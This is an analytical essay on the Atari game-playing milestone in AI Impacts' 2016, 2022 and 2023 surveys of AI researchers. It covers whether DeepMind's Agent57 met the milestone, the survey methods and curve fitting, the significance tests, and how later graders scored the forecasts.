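# The all-Atari milestone in the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers

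## The 2016 question, the first forecasts and Agent57

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires in which machine learning researchers estimate when AI will be able to do particular things, from folding laundry to taking over all human work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI development, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, it asked when AI could outperform professional game testers on all the video games for Atari's early home consoles. In March 2020 the AI company DeepMind announced that its system Agent57 had beaten a recorded human score on each of the 57 games in the standard Atari test set, which arguably met the milestone. Yet in 2022 and 2023 the researchers' typical answer was still a date some years ahead.

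### The wording and the first forecasts

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey. The organisers wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues in machine learning, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Each respondent who reached the section on narrow tasks saw four of its 32 tasks, chosen at random. The organisers expected the whole questionnaire to take about twelve minutes, which left little time for the Atari question.

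The task in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* is to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The organisers added that this includes "games like Frostbite", which require "planning to achieve sub-goals" and had "posed problems for deep Q-networks". (The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a DeepMind system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the screen image.) In another item, they mentioned that DQN already outperformed professional testers on 47% of games. These were presumably the easier games.

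Respondents had to say when the task would be "feasible", meaning that "one of the best resourced labs" could build the system "in less than a year if they chose to". A lab's lack of interest in Atari was therefore no reason to give a late date. Under this definition, a task also becomes feasible before it is completed. If Agent57 did complete the task in March 2020, the task was feasible throughout the previous twelve months, because a lab was less than a year from finishing it.

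The organisers asked about timing in two ways. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until the task would be feasible with a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Under the fixed-years framing, other respondents gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answer to each version, while Grace and Salvatier's paper gives an aggregate forecast that combines the two groups.

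| Measure | Respondents | Forecast for the Atari milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Median answers, fixed probabilities | 19 | 10% in 5 years (2021), 50% in 10 years (2026), 90% in 15 years (2031) |
| Median answers, fixed years | 20 | 50% in 10 years (2026), 60% in 20 years (2036), 92.5% in 50 years (2066) |
| Aggregate forecast, both framings | 38 | 50% in 8.8 years (early 2025) |

To get the aggregate, Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a full curve $F_i(t)$, the probability that respondent $i$ would give to the task being feasible within $t$ years. They did this by fitting a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, as closely as possible to the three points. Then they averaged the curves:

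$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The 8.8 years is the point at which $\bar F(t)$ reaches one half. The paper's table confusingly labels this number "median", meaning the median of the averaged distribution, not the median reply.

An average of curves can cross 50% earlier than the median answer does. If three respondents put the chance within ten years at 95%, 50% and 15%, the median is 50% but the average is 53%, so the averaged curve passes 50% a little before year ten. The gap between 8.8 and 10 years is minor, and an effect like this, together with the imperfect fit of the curves, is enough to explain it.

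The two framings gave oddly different forecasts. The median answer was a 90% chance by 2031 in the group asked for dates, but only a 60% chance by 2036 in the group asked for probabilities. Some inconsistency is unsurprising, because the groups were small and made up of different people. But AI Impacts found that, for most of the survey's tasks and occupations, people give later forecasts when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked for the year it will reach a given probability. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which framing predicts better, so they averaged the two. For Atari, the two framings happen to agree at ten years, which makes 2026 the most robust date from the 2016 survey.

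It is still not very reliable, because only 19 or 20 people answered each version and their answers look coarse. Seven of the 32 tasks, including assembling Lego sets and reading a text aloud like a voice actor, had exactly the same three medians of 5, 10 and 15 years. Those look more like round numbers for "fairly soon" than estimates based on what Frostbite or Skiing would require.

### What Agent57 did

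Researchers had been testing learning systems on the same set of Atari 2600 games since the early 2010s, usually by comparing average scores, but high averages hid complete failures on some games. Just before Agent57, the best systems beat the human baseline (the recorded human score on each game) on 51 or 52 of the 57 games but learned next to nothing on some of the others. In DeepMind's announcement of 31 March 2020, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) named four games on which such systems had consistently failed: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. The first two require long exploration before any reward, and in the other two it is hard to tell which earlier action earned the reward.

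In the accompanying paper, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, reported the first system of its kind to exceed the human baseline on all 57. They used one learning method with one group of settings throughout, though each game had its own training run. They measured success on a scale where random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

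The margins vary enormously, as four of the games show. The percentages here follow from the raw scores in the paper.

| Game | Random play | Human baseline | Agent57 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 541,281 | 12,676% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 9,352 | 197% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 79,716 | 115% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 | 101% |

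Frostbite, the one game that the survey's organisers had singled out as hard, was not hard for AI systems by 2020. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system, had scored even higher on it than Agent57 did, while scoring zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The last game in which an AI system beat the human score was Skiing, and that result is close to a tie. Agent57 finished 134 points ahead, with a reported spread of 608 points either way. Its final scores are also the highest point that a running average reached during training, which favours the agent when results are close.

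Badia and colleagues report that Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within the first 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion to pass it on Skiing, which is roughly 41 years at the console's 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a paper on a successor that needed less play, lists Agent57's average score on the game Alien as 3,094 points after a billion frames, less than half the human score, and about 253,000 after 90 billion. This long training doesn't count against the milestone as worded, because the organisers set no limit on training. In the neighbouring item, about beating novices at half the games, they allowed only 20 minutes of play. Agent57's hardware was fairly ordinary, with one graphics processor doing the learning while 256 copies of the game ran in parallel.

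### Grace's assessment

The day after the announcement, Katja Grace, who had run the 2016 survey with John Salvatier, considered whether it resolved the forecast. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) divides that question into four tests.

She first asked whether Agent57 had outperformed "professional game testers". She thought it had for at least 49 of the games, because she traced the baseline to the 2015 DQN paper, which used a professional tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes, with the sound off and no pausing or saving. She assumed a similar standard for the remaining games. She doubted that the tester was a top player, since a quick online search found higher scores.

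Others had already made that last point more forcefully. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected the human world records for 58 Atari games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on a scale where the usual baseline is 100%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) later extended the records to all 57 standard games and used them to argue that existing systems, including Agent57, were far from superhuman. Badia and colleagues themselves conceded that the baseline might underestimate what people can do.

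This objection to the word "superhuman" seems right, but it is weaker against the Atari milestone, because the organisers asked about professional testers, not record holders. The tester's two hours of practice are a more serious problem. A professional who spent a few weeks on Skiing would presumably improve, and an improvement of little more than 1% on the normalised scale would have erased Agent57's lead. The organisers never specified how much practice to assume. Agent57 could also play for up to 30 minutes a round, while the tester had five. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in easy games such as Atlantis the score grows roughly in line with the time allowed, so some of the very large margins mean less than they appear to. Extra minutes do not help in Skiing, which is a race against the clock.

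Grace's impression was that Agent57 passed the second test, "no game-specific knowledge", under any likely meaning of the phrase, though she said she knew little about the technical details. Those details mostly support her. Toromanoff and colleagues describe two common ways researchers give a system such knowledge: ending a training round when the player loses a life, and offering only the joystick moves that matter in that game. Badia and colleagues did neither, judging by the settings they list.

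Grace found the word "all" harder to interpret. Atari and other companies published hundreds of games for the 2600 alone, and Agent57 played 57. She guessed that most respondents had the standard test set in mind, or at most the games for the 2600. To judge whether success on the 57 would carry over to the rest, she looked at how they were chosen. The test set's creators started from 381 games listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that had their own page, a single-player mode and a few other practical features, and drew 50 of those at random. Five more had served as a training set, and Grace could not say where the last two came from. Since she saw nothing in the selection that favoured easy games, she inferred that a well-resourced lab could master any Atari 2600 game with at most another year's work.

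The inference is reasonable, but a random draw supports "nearly all" better than it supports "all". If two of the 123 eligible games had been too hard for Agent57, a draw of 50 would have missed both about 35% of the time. Grace raised a related worry, that after eight years of work on these games the field's methods might suit them and not others. She thought the difference was unlikely to take more than a year to make up, and the definition of "feasible" allows that year. This is still a judgement about what a lab could have done, and no one had demonstrated it.

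Her fourth test was whether anything else was wrong with the result. She knew of nothing, but proposed to "wait a few weeks and see if anything comes up". One possible problem, already described in print, was that the standard Atari software is deterministic. The same moves always lead to the same outcome, so a system can in principle score well by memorising a sequence. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", in which the software sometimes repeats the previous move at random. Badia and colleagues left this option off and relied on a random number of idle moves at the start of each game. It is hard to say how much this choice matters. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested an older system, Rainbow, with sticky actions and without the two shortcuts described above, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the world record. Agent57 did not use the shortcuts, so its loss might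 well be smaller, but it had almost no margin on Skiing.

Grace concluded that the task was "more likely than not" feasible by April 2020, though some later graders of the forecasts disagreed. If she was right, the milestone arrived before the date by which the median respondent gave it a 10% chance, and about six years before the date by which they gave it a 50% chance. Even well-calibrated forecasters should see about one in ten of their 10% events come true, and the survey covered 32 tasks. Grace also noted that the 10% figure came from only 19 replies. She was pleased to have any prediction to check, given what the same researchers had forecast about the end of human labour, and advised waiting for a few more results "before reading much into it".

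## The 2022 survey: the question repeated after Agent57

By June 2022 Agent57's result was more than two years old. On 8 June, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, another team of survey researchers (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) listed two tasks from the 2016 survey that AI had since achieved: the Atari milestone, by Agent57, and poker, by Pluribus, a system that had beaten top players in 2019. Four days later AI Impacts opened its second survey with both tasks still on the list.

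### The sample and the wording

The organisers repeated the question deliberately. Grace (2022) called the survey "as similar to the 2016 one as practical" when she announced the first results. In their paper on the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) likewise write that they kept all the 2016 tasks "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be achieved". The organisers had good reason to be strict, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions for their own 2019 survey, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the results page for the new survey, warns that much of their data is not directly comparable as a result.

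AI Impacts started with researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. It randomly assigned about half of them to a different survey team and emailed roughly 4,271 of the others. Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 people replied (17%) and 536 finished the survey. Each person again saw a random selection of the questions. If that included four of the 32 tasks, as in 2016 and 2023, roughly 70 to 90 people saw the Atari question, or around 40 for each framing. These figures are estimates from the survey design, not a published count, but they suggest a group about twice the size of the one in 2016.

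The 2022 respondents were also mostly different people. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay comparing the two surveys, Scott Alexander counts 45 who had also taken part in 2016. AI Impacts gave returning participants the same questions as before, so perhaps five or six of the Atari answers came from people who had answered in 2016. Any change between the two surveys therefore mainly reflects a difference between samples, and is weak evidence of whether individual researchers changed their minds.

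The organisers changed one phrase in the Atari question. In 2016 they wrote that games like Frostbite "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, and in 2022 AI Impacts changed this to "initially posed problems". Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they made "minor edits" of this kind to keep the descriptions accurate. Alexander's remark that the wording stayed the same is therefore slightly inaccurate, although the task and the definition of "feasible" did not change.

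Someone at AI Impacts had evidently noticed that the sentence was out of date, but the word "initially" only indicates that Frostbite was no longer the obstacle it had been for the first systems. The organisers did not mention Agent57, or the games that AI systems had taken longest to master, such as Skiing. All the dated references in their list of tasks are from 2015 or 2016, including the two under the Atari question. The neighbouring question, about beating novices, still gave the original DQN's results as context. A respondent who relied on these notes would have seen the field as it was six years earlier.

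### How a respondent could answer "already done"

The form had no box for a task that AI had already achieved. Someone who thought the task was done could enter zero years in all three blanks under the fixed-probabilities framing, or 100% in all three under the fixed-years framing. Alexander notes that a few respondents did answer zero, but he doesn't say how many or on which tasks.

Both kinds of reply, three zeros in the blanks for years and three entries of 100%, would have survived the data cleaning. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say that for the 2022 survey they excluded sets of probabilities that fell over time, which is logically impossible, and sets that added up to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. They also excluded incomplete answers and answers without a number.

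Less careful ways of expressing the same opinion would have fared worse. A respondent who wrongly thought that the three percentages should add up to 100 might have entered 100%, 0% and 0% to say that the task was done, and the organisers would have discarded this answer because the probabilities fell. A respondent who wrote "done" would have given no number. The organisers replaced "never" with the longest wait that any other respondent had given, but they describe no similar rule for "already". If someone wrote "2020" in a blank meant for a number of years, the organisers' correction for calendar dates, which subtracts 2022, would have produced a wait of minus two years.

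These cases are hypothetical, and the exclusions are too few to matter much anyway. At most 219 of the survey's 5,218 answers across all tasks, occupations and broader milestones were excluded, or about 4%.

The curve-fitting is a bigger difficulty. As in 2016, the organisers turned each person's three answers into a gamma distribution before averaging. Its cumulative probability is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

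where $k$ and $\theta$ are the two parameters that the fitting procedure adjusts. Whatever their values, $F(0)=0$: the curve always gives the task no chance of being feasible at the moment of the survey. Three zeros, however, require the curve to pass through 10%, 50% and 90% at that very moment. If the procedure minimises the squared gaps between curve and answers, the total is

$$(0-0.1)^2+(0-0.5)^2+(0-0.9)^2 = 1.07$$

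for every possible choice of $k$ and $\theta$. No curve fits better than any other, so the result depends on how the programmer handled the case. A simple remedy is to replace zero with a tiny positive number. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did that in a different calculation, where a zero would have forced them to divide by zero, but they don't mention it for the milestones.

Three answers of 100% cause a milder problem. Many different gamma curves can get arbitrarily close to 100% by year ten. One might pass 50% after a week and another after three years, and both would match the answers almost perfectly. A respondent given the fixed-years framing therefore could not show whether they meant "this happened in 2020" or "this will certainly happen by 2032".

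How much this matters for the aggregate forecast depends on the number of such replies. Suppose that a share $z$ of respondents think the task is done, and that the software correctly gives them a curve that jumps to 100% at once. If $G(t)$ is the average curve of everyone else, the aggregate is

$$\bar F(t) = z + (1-z)\,G(t)$$

If $z$ is one in ten, the aggregate reaches 50% when the other respondents' average reaches 44%, so a few zeros would bring the date forward only slightly, even with ideal handling. The median answer avoids the problem because it requires no curve, and a zero counts as the shortest possible wait.

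### The 2027 date

AI Impacts published its results page on 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed. The page gives forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and for some occupations, but none for the 32 tasks. At the time, anyone who wanted the Atari forecast had to calculate it from the anonymised dataset.

Alexander later tabulated the dates for all 32 tasks. For Atari, he gives 2027 as the year when the median respondent expected a 50% chance, compared with 2026 in the first survey. He lists no 10% or 90% dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues plot the 2022 aggregate forecast for Atari on a chart but do not print the number.

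The median wait fell from ten years in the 2016 survey to five in the 2022 survey, so the predicted date moved by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. If the 2022 group had still expected a ten-year wait, the date would have moved to 2032. An unchanged date would have required an answer of four years, and the one-year difference may be only rounding, since people who are guessing write "5" more readily than "4".

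Like the 2016 answers, the 2022 answers look rounded. In Alexander's table, half of the 32 tasks have an even-odds date of 2027, among them folding laundry, assembling Lego sets and imitating a Taylor Swift song. Another six have 2032. So for more than two thirds of the tasks, the typical researcher's answer was exactly five or ten years.

How the answers are summarized can also move the forecast date by far more than a year. Grace and Salvatier averaged the 2016 group's curves and got a 50% chance by early 2025, while Zhang and colleagues took medians of the fitted parameters and got late 2033. The 2026 and 2027 dates are comparable only because Alexander used median answers for both years.

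A median of five years means that at least half of those who answered put a 50% chance of reaching the milestone five or more years away. The rest could have given any answer from zero upwards, so a sizeable minority may have thought the task was finished, though Alexander's "a few" suggests that the minority was small.

### Why a future date?

After the task questions, respondents could use optional boxes to comment on their interpretation and name the considerations that had mattered to them. The published accounts of the survey don't discuss any comments about Atari, so respondents' reasons for giving a future date are largely a matter of conjecture.

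The simplest explanation is that many respondents had not heard of Agent57 or had forgotten it. NeurIPS and ICML cover all of machine learning, and someone who works on medical images has little need to follow Atari scores. The organisers asked respondents for their main areas of research, so it should be possible to check whether specialists in reinforcement learning, Agent57's field, gave earlier dates. If they did not, unfamiliarity with Agent57 would be a poor explanation.

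Others may have known about the 57 games and taken "all Atari games" literally, a possibility Grace had considered in 2020. This reading justifies some doubt about whether the task was complete, but it doesn't easily justify an estimate of five years. Given the definition of "feasible", a literal reader who shared Grace's view of the remaining games should still have answered zero or close to it. An answer of 2027 makes sense only if some of the untested games are believed to be much harder than Montezuma's Revenge or Skiing.

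A stronger human standard would make a late date more reasonable. The question is about professional game testers, but Alexander's table gives the task as "Beat the best human Atari players without game-specific knowledge". If a careful writer with the survey in front of him could restate the task this way, some respondents probably misread it the same way during a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. Agent57 had not reached the milestone if the standard was the world records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected, so a date some years ahead was a sensible forecast on that reading. "No game-specific knowledge" could also be read more strictly. Agent57 trained separately on each game, and a strict reader might have wanted one trained system that could play them all.

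The question's wording may also have misled people. A question that begins "How many years until" implies that the event has not happened, and respondents generally assume that the people who wrote a survey know their subject. A researcher who vaguely remembered that DeepMind had solved Atari could have concluded that the question must mean something harder. The word "initially" might have strengthened that impression, since it implies progress, yet the question still asked for a date. Alexander considers this explanation for finished tasks in general, but doubts it because of how respondents answered on some other tasks.

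The poker question helps a little in choosing between these explanations. It asks when AI could play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Zhang and colleagues had counted both this milestone and the Atari one as achieved, and so did all three judges whom Alexander consulted. Yet the median date for poker was also 2027. Doubts about obscure Atari cartridges or record scores cannot explain the poker date, but unfamiliarity with the result, suspicion of the question and a habit of writing "5" could each explain both dates. However, Pluribus beat leading professionals without entering the tournament, so a strict reader could have judged the poker milestone unmet too.

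## The 2023 survey: whether the forecast moved

AI Impacts asked researchers about Atari for a third time in October 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS and ICML, as before, plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies (15%), about four times as many as in 2022. Each respondent saw four of 39 tasks, which were the original 32 plus seven new ones. Each task received around 250 estimates, perhaps three times as many as Atari had in 2022.

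### The rule on finished tasks

The organisers again kept every task from 2016, finished or not. Grace and colleagues published their paper as a preprint in January 2024 and as a journal article in October 2025. They don't say in either version whether they count Atari as finished, although Grace thought in 2020 that it probably was.

The rule kept the surveys comparable and spared the organisers from deciding disputable cases. But they could have kept the question and added a note to the results. Without a note, Atari counts in their totals in the same way as folding laundry, which no one thought AI had mastered. For example, they report that forecasts for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, while 11 moved later. A later date for a task that AI has yet to do means that researchers have become less optimistic, but if Agent57 did meet the Atari milestone, a later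 date for Atari only means that the forecast has become less accurate.

### Atari's place among the tasks

For tasks included in both surveys, the date at which the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance moved one year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues give no date for Atari in either survey, but the order of the tasks in their charts narrows down the possible dates.

One chart ranks the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey from soonest to latest forecast, and Atari is 22nd. It comes after fine-tuning a language model, which respondents expected by 2028, and before writing a *New York Times* bestseller, which AI Impacts puts at about 2030. The even-odds date for Atari was therefore probably between 2028 and 2030.

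Another chart ranks the milestones by how much earlier their dates became after 2022. The bestseller task is at the top and accounts for about a quarter of the average shift. The Decoder reported that its date moved from around 2038 to around 2030. Atari ranks below 27 of the repeated tasks, and only 21 of those moved earlier, so Atari must be one of the 11 tasks whose forecast moved later.

This conflicts with a remark in the paper by Grace and colleagues that the forecasts for all four occupations in the survey moved earlier. Truck driving is below Atari in the same ranking, so if the ranking is right and the truck driving forecast moved earlier, the Atari forecast did too, and the count of 21 is far too low. The remark is more likely to be the mistake, because in the paper's significance test the expected wait for automated truck driving is slightly longer in 2023 than in 2022.

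Atari's date may not have followed the general trend because OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT between the two surveys gave researchers an obvious reason to revise their forecasts about language and code, but not about Atari. The biggest moves were for writing a bestseller, translating a newly discovered language, the Putnam mathematics competition and writing simple Python code. Of the eight tasks at the bottom of the chart, five are games (poker, Angry Birds, Starcraft and the two Atari tasks), and the others involve laundry, Lego and sorting lists.

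The order of the 2023 dates is also odd because respondents expected AI to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play before it beat professionals at all of them with unlimited training. Twenty minutes is only 72,000 frames, while Agent57 had needed 78 billion. Anyone thinking of Agent57 would presumably have reversed the order. Mostly different people answered the two questions, so this isn't a contradiction in any one person's views, but it suggests that few of them had Agent57 in mind.

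Poker, which other researchers had also counted as achieved, ranked fifth in 2023, far ahead of Atari. A general habit of answering "five years" would not produce that gap. Something specific to the Atari question probably contributed, such as the word "all" or a demanding interpretation of the human standard, although the poker result may simply have been better known.

### What the significance test can detect

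The 2022 survey had only 70 to 90 answers on Atari, so the later date could easily be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested each milestone for this, using only the answers given under the fixed-probabilities framing, about half of the total.

They used a version of Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. A trimmed mean is the average of the answers that remain after discarding the highest and lowest, often a fifth at each end. Trimming is sensible here because the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years in 2023, and one such answer would dominate an ordinary average. But it also removes the shortest answers. If a fifth is trimmed from each end, and fewer than a fifth of respondents answered zero because they thought the task was done, none of those zeros enters the average directly. The test is therefore a poor way to find out whether more people had heard of Agent57.

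| Task | Difference in trimmed means (years) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | −0.44 | −2.67 to 1.80 | 0.70 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 1.60 | −0.37 to 3.56 | 0.10 |
| World Series of Poker | 1.04 | −1.44 to 3.52 | 0.37 |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 6.06 | 2.42 to 9.70 | 0.004 |

The p-value of 0.70 means that a gap at least as large as Atari's would appear about 70% of the time if the two groups had the same expectations, so the gap is no evidence of a change. Atari is not unusual in this, since only seven of the 32 tasks have a p-value below 0.05. The forecasts for all seven moved earlier.

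The paper doesn't define the sign or the unit of Atari's −0.44, but the sign is easy to work out from other questions. The bestseller and the two questions about AI taking over all human work have large positive differences, and their dates are known to have moved earlier in 2023, so Atari's negative difference means its date moved later.

The figures could be based on calendar dates or on waits counted from each survey. Waits are more likely, because respondents answered in that form. The number of tasks that moved later also fits waits better. In the aggregate forecast, 11 of the 32 tasks moved later, but only five have a negative difference. The surveys were about fourteen months apart, so if the figures are based on waits, any task whose wait fell by less than that also moved to a later date. Including those tasks brings the total to ten. This check is rough, because the aggregate uses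 both framings.

If $d$ is the 2022 wait minus the 2023 wait, the date moved later by

$$1.17 - d$$

years, where 1.17 is fourteen months. For Atari this gives $1.17 + 0.44 \approx 1.6$ years. (If the figures were calendar dates, the shift would be only about five months.) The interval runs from 0.6 years earlier to 3.8 years later.

"The forecast did not change" could mean two different things. If researchers still thought the milestone was as many years away as in 2022, $d$ would be 0, and the expected date would have moved later. If they still expected it on the same date, $d$ would be 1.17. Both values are well inside the interval, so the test cannot distinguish between these cases. The best single estimate is closer to 0 than to 1.17.

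### The gap between conferences

The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, so adding four venues in 2023 could have changed the result by itself. To check, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences with the rest, and concluded that the groups had similar opinions. The groups' even-odds dates differ by less than 0.6 years for 30 of the 32 repeated tasks. The exceptions are telephone banking, with a gap of 1.3 years, and Atari, with a gap of 4.5 years that Grace and colleagues don't comment on.

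The table gives the Atari gap as −4.5 without showing which group was subtracted from which. Its caption mentions the original conferences first, so the natural reading is "original minus new", which would mean that NeurIPS and ICML authors expected the milestone about four and a half years sooner. That is a guess from word order, and the table has no milestone with a known answer to check it against.

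Whether the forecast moved at all between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could depend on how the unexplained minus sign is read. About 58% of the 2023 sample had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If the other 42% gave dates 4.5 years later, they pushed the combined date back by roughly $0.42 \times 4.5 \approx 1.9$ years. That is enough to account for the whole 1.6-year delay, and researchers from the original conferences would have hardly changed their forecast. If the other 42% gave *earlier* dates, the delay among NeurIPS and ICML authors was about 3.5 years. These estimates are crude, because averaged curves don't combine this simply and the 1.6-year figure comes from only one framing.

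The cause of the gap is unknown. It is unlikely to be a general disagreement about games, because the groups differ by only 0.1 years on the 20-minute Atari task and 0.5 years on Angry Birds. Perhaps one group knew more about Agent57, but nothing in the published results tests that.

The table may also contain an error, because its other gaps are suspiciously small given how much researchers disagree. On the Putnam competition, the two groups of venues differ by only 0.05 years, although the interval for the change between 2022 and 2023 is almost 16 years wide. On proving publishable theorems, the gap is 0.07 years and the interval is over 14 years wide. Two random halves of the sample would normally differ by more than that. Without a recalculation from the organisers' public data, the 4.5-year gap is a reason to distrust the comparison with 2022, but only weak evidence about the researchers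 themselves.

### The comparison with 2016

Over the longer period, Grace and colleagues compare the 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with those in the later surveys, and find that 15 moved later and three moved earlier. They don't name the 18 tasks. The main chart in the paper on the 2016 survey also shows 18 tasks, including Atari, so these are probably the same ones.

In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of the Atari milestone by early 2025. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was somewhere around 2028 to 2030, roughly three to five years later. The median answers that Alexander tabulated had moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022.

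Some of the difference could come from how the forecasts were calculated. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both require judgement. Small changes to the organisers' code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date for machines outperforming people at every task from 2059 to 2060. Similar changes could explain a one-year difference on Atari, but a difference of three to five years is harder to explain this way.

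The expected wait for the milestone fell from almost nine years in 2016 to between four and six in 2023. But more than seven years passed between those two surveys, so the expected date kept getting later, including after Agent57 had arguably reached the milestone in March 2020.

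## How graders judged the milestone, and what it says about calibration

Whether the later dates in 2022 and 2023 were mistakes depends on whether Agent57 had met the milestone. Grace thought in 2020 that it probably had. In 2023 two writers graded all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, decided that Agent57 had not met the milestone, and drew conclusions about how well AI researchers forecast.

### The two verdicts

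The first grader was Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research group. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the tasks had happened by February 2023 and that 22, including Atari, had not. He kept his justifications in a separate appendix. In the discussions under the post, he defended several other verdicts at length but gave no reason for the Atari verdict. He knew about Agent57. To check whether AI could explain how a game is played, he asked ChatGPT to imagine watching Agent57 play Montezuma's Revenge, and he found ChatGPT's summary very clear.

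Levermore's rule for "feasible" may explain his verdict. He counted a task only if an AI system had publicly done it, not if a lab merely could have, and he admitted that this was conservative. Under that rule, Grace's inference from 57 games to the hundreds of others doesn't count, because nobody had demonstrated the result on those other games. She and Levermore could have agreed on every fact about Agent57 and still disagreed about whether the milestone had been met.

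The rule may not be the whole explanation, though. A commenter asked Levermore which tasks the top labs could have finished by then if they had started a year earlier. He named Angry Birds, laundry, Go with limited practice, and beating novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play. If he had thought the Atari milestone was unmet only because some games were untested, it would have been an obvious addition to his list. But he spent less than 15 minutes on the answer and put little weight on it.

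Alexander marks the Atari milestone as unmet in "Through a Glass Darkly" without comment. He probably judged it unmet because he paraphrases the task as beating the best human players, not professional testers.

The two gradings are not fully independent either. Alexander was preparing his own when he read Levermore's post, and he replied with a list of verdicts he would have given differently, which did not include Atari. His grades for the 2016 survey differed from Levermore's on only one task, the high school history essay, which he counted as done. Grace's verdict follows the survey's definition of "feasible" more closely than either of theirs, which is a reason to work out what changes if she was right.

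### The effect on the Brier score

Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing to estimate the chance that each task would be feasible within 5.5 years. He chose 5.5 because 6.5 years had passed, and a lab may take up to a year to complete a task once it is feasible. He rounded each estimate down to the nearest probability in the survey, and rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. Atari's medians were 10% at five years and 50% at ten, so he assigned it 10%.

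The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the task happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Levermore's rule puts 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%. Six of the 24 happened, and each of those adds $0.9^2=0.81$. The other 18 add 0.01 each. The seven tasks at 50% add 0.25 each whatever the outcome, and poker adds 0.01:

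$$B=\frac{6(0.81)+18(0.01)+7(0.25)+0.01}{32}=\frac{6.80}{32}\approx 0.21$$

Counting Atari as met raises its term from 0.01 to 0.81 and the score to $7.60/32\approx 0.24$. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A change of this size had already happened once. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then revised two verdicts after reading Alexander's comments. He decided that AI had not beaten the best Starcraft players, which left the score unchanged because that task had been given a 50% chance. He also decided that AI could explain its game play, which raised the score to 0.21 because that task had been given a 10% chance. His 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was seven to 15. If all the doubtful tasks had been given a 10% chance, the score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34.

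Levermore concluded that the researchers had done "a fairly good job", partly because their score would have been worse had their dates been later or earlier. He reports that it would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. Counting the Atari milestone as met doesn't affect this comparison, because its forecast stays at 10% in both variants and so adds the same 0.025 to each score.

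The margins are less certain. Applying his stated rule to his published medians reproduces the 0.21 but gives 0.24 and 0.25 for the variants, so he may have handled some of the shifted dates differently. The table uses the recalculated figures.

| Tasks counted as met | Dates 1.5 times further away | Actual forecasts | Dates 1.5 times closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's ten | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
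| The ten and Atari | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| The ten, Atari and the history essay | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The last row adds Atari to Alexander's list. On those grades, the 2016 panel did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to everything. This is partly due to rounding. Drawing a straight line between the medians puts Atari at 14% and gives the panel a score of 0.25, which is a tie.

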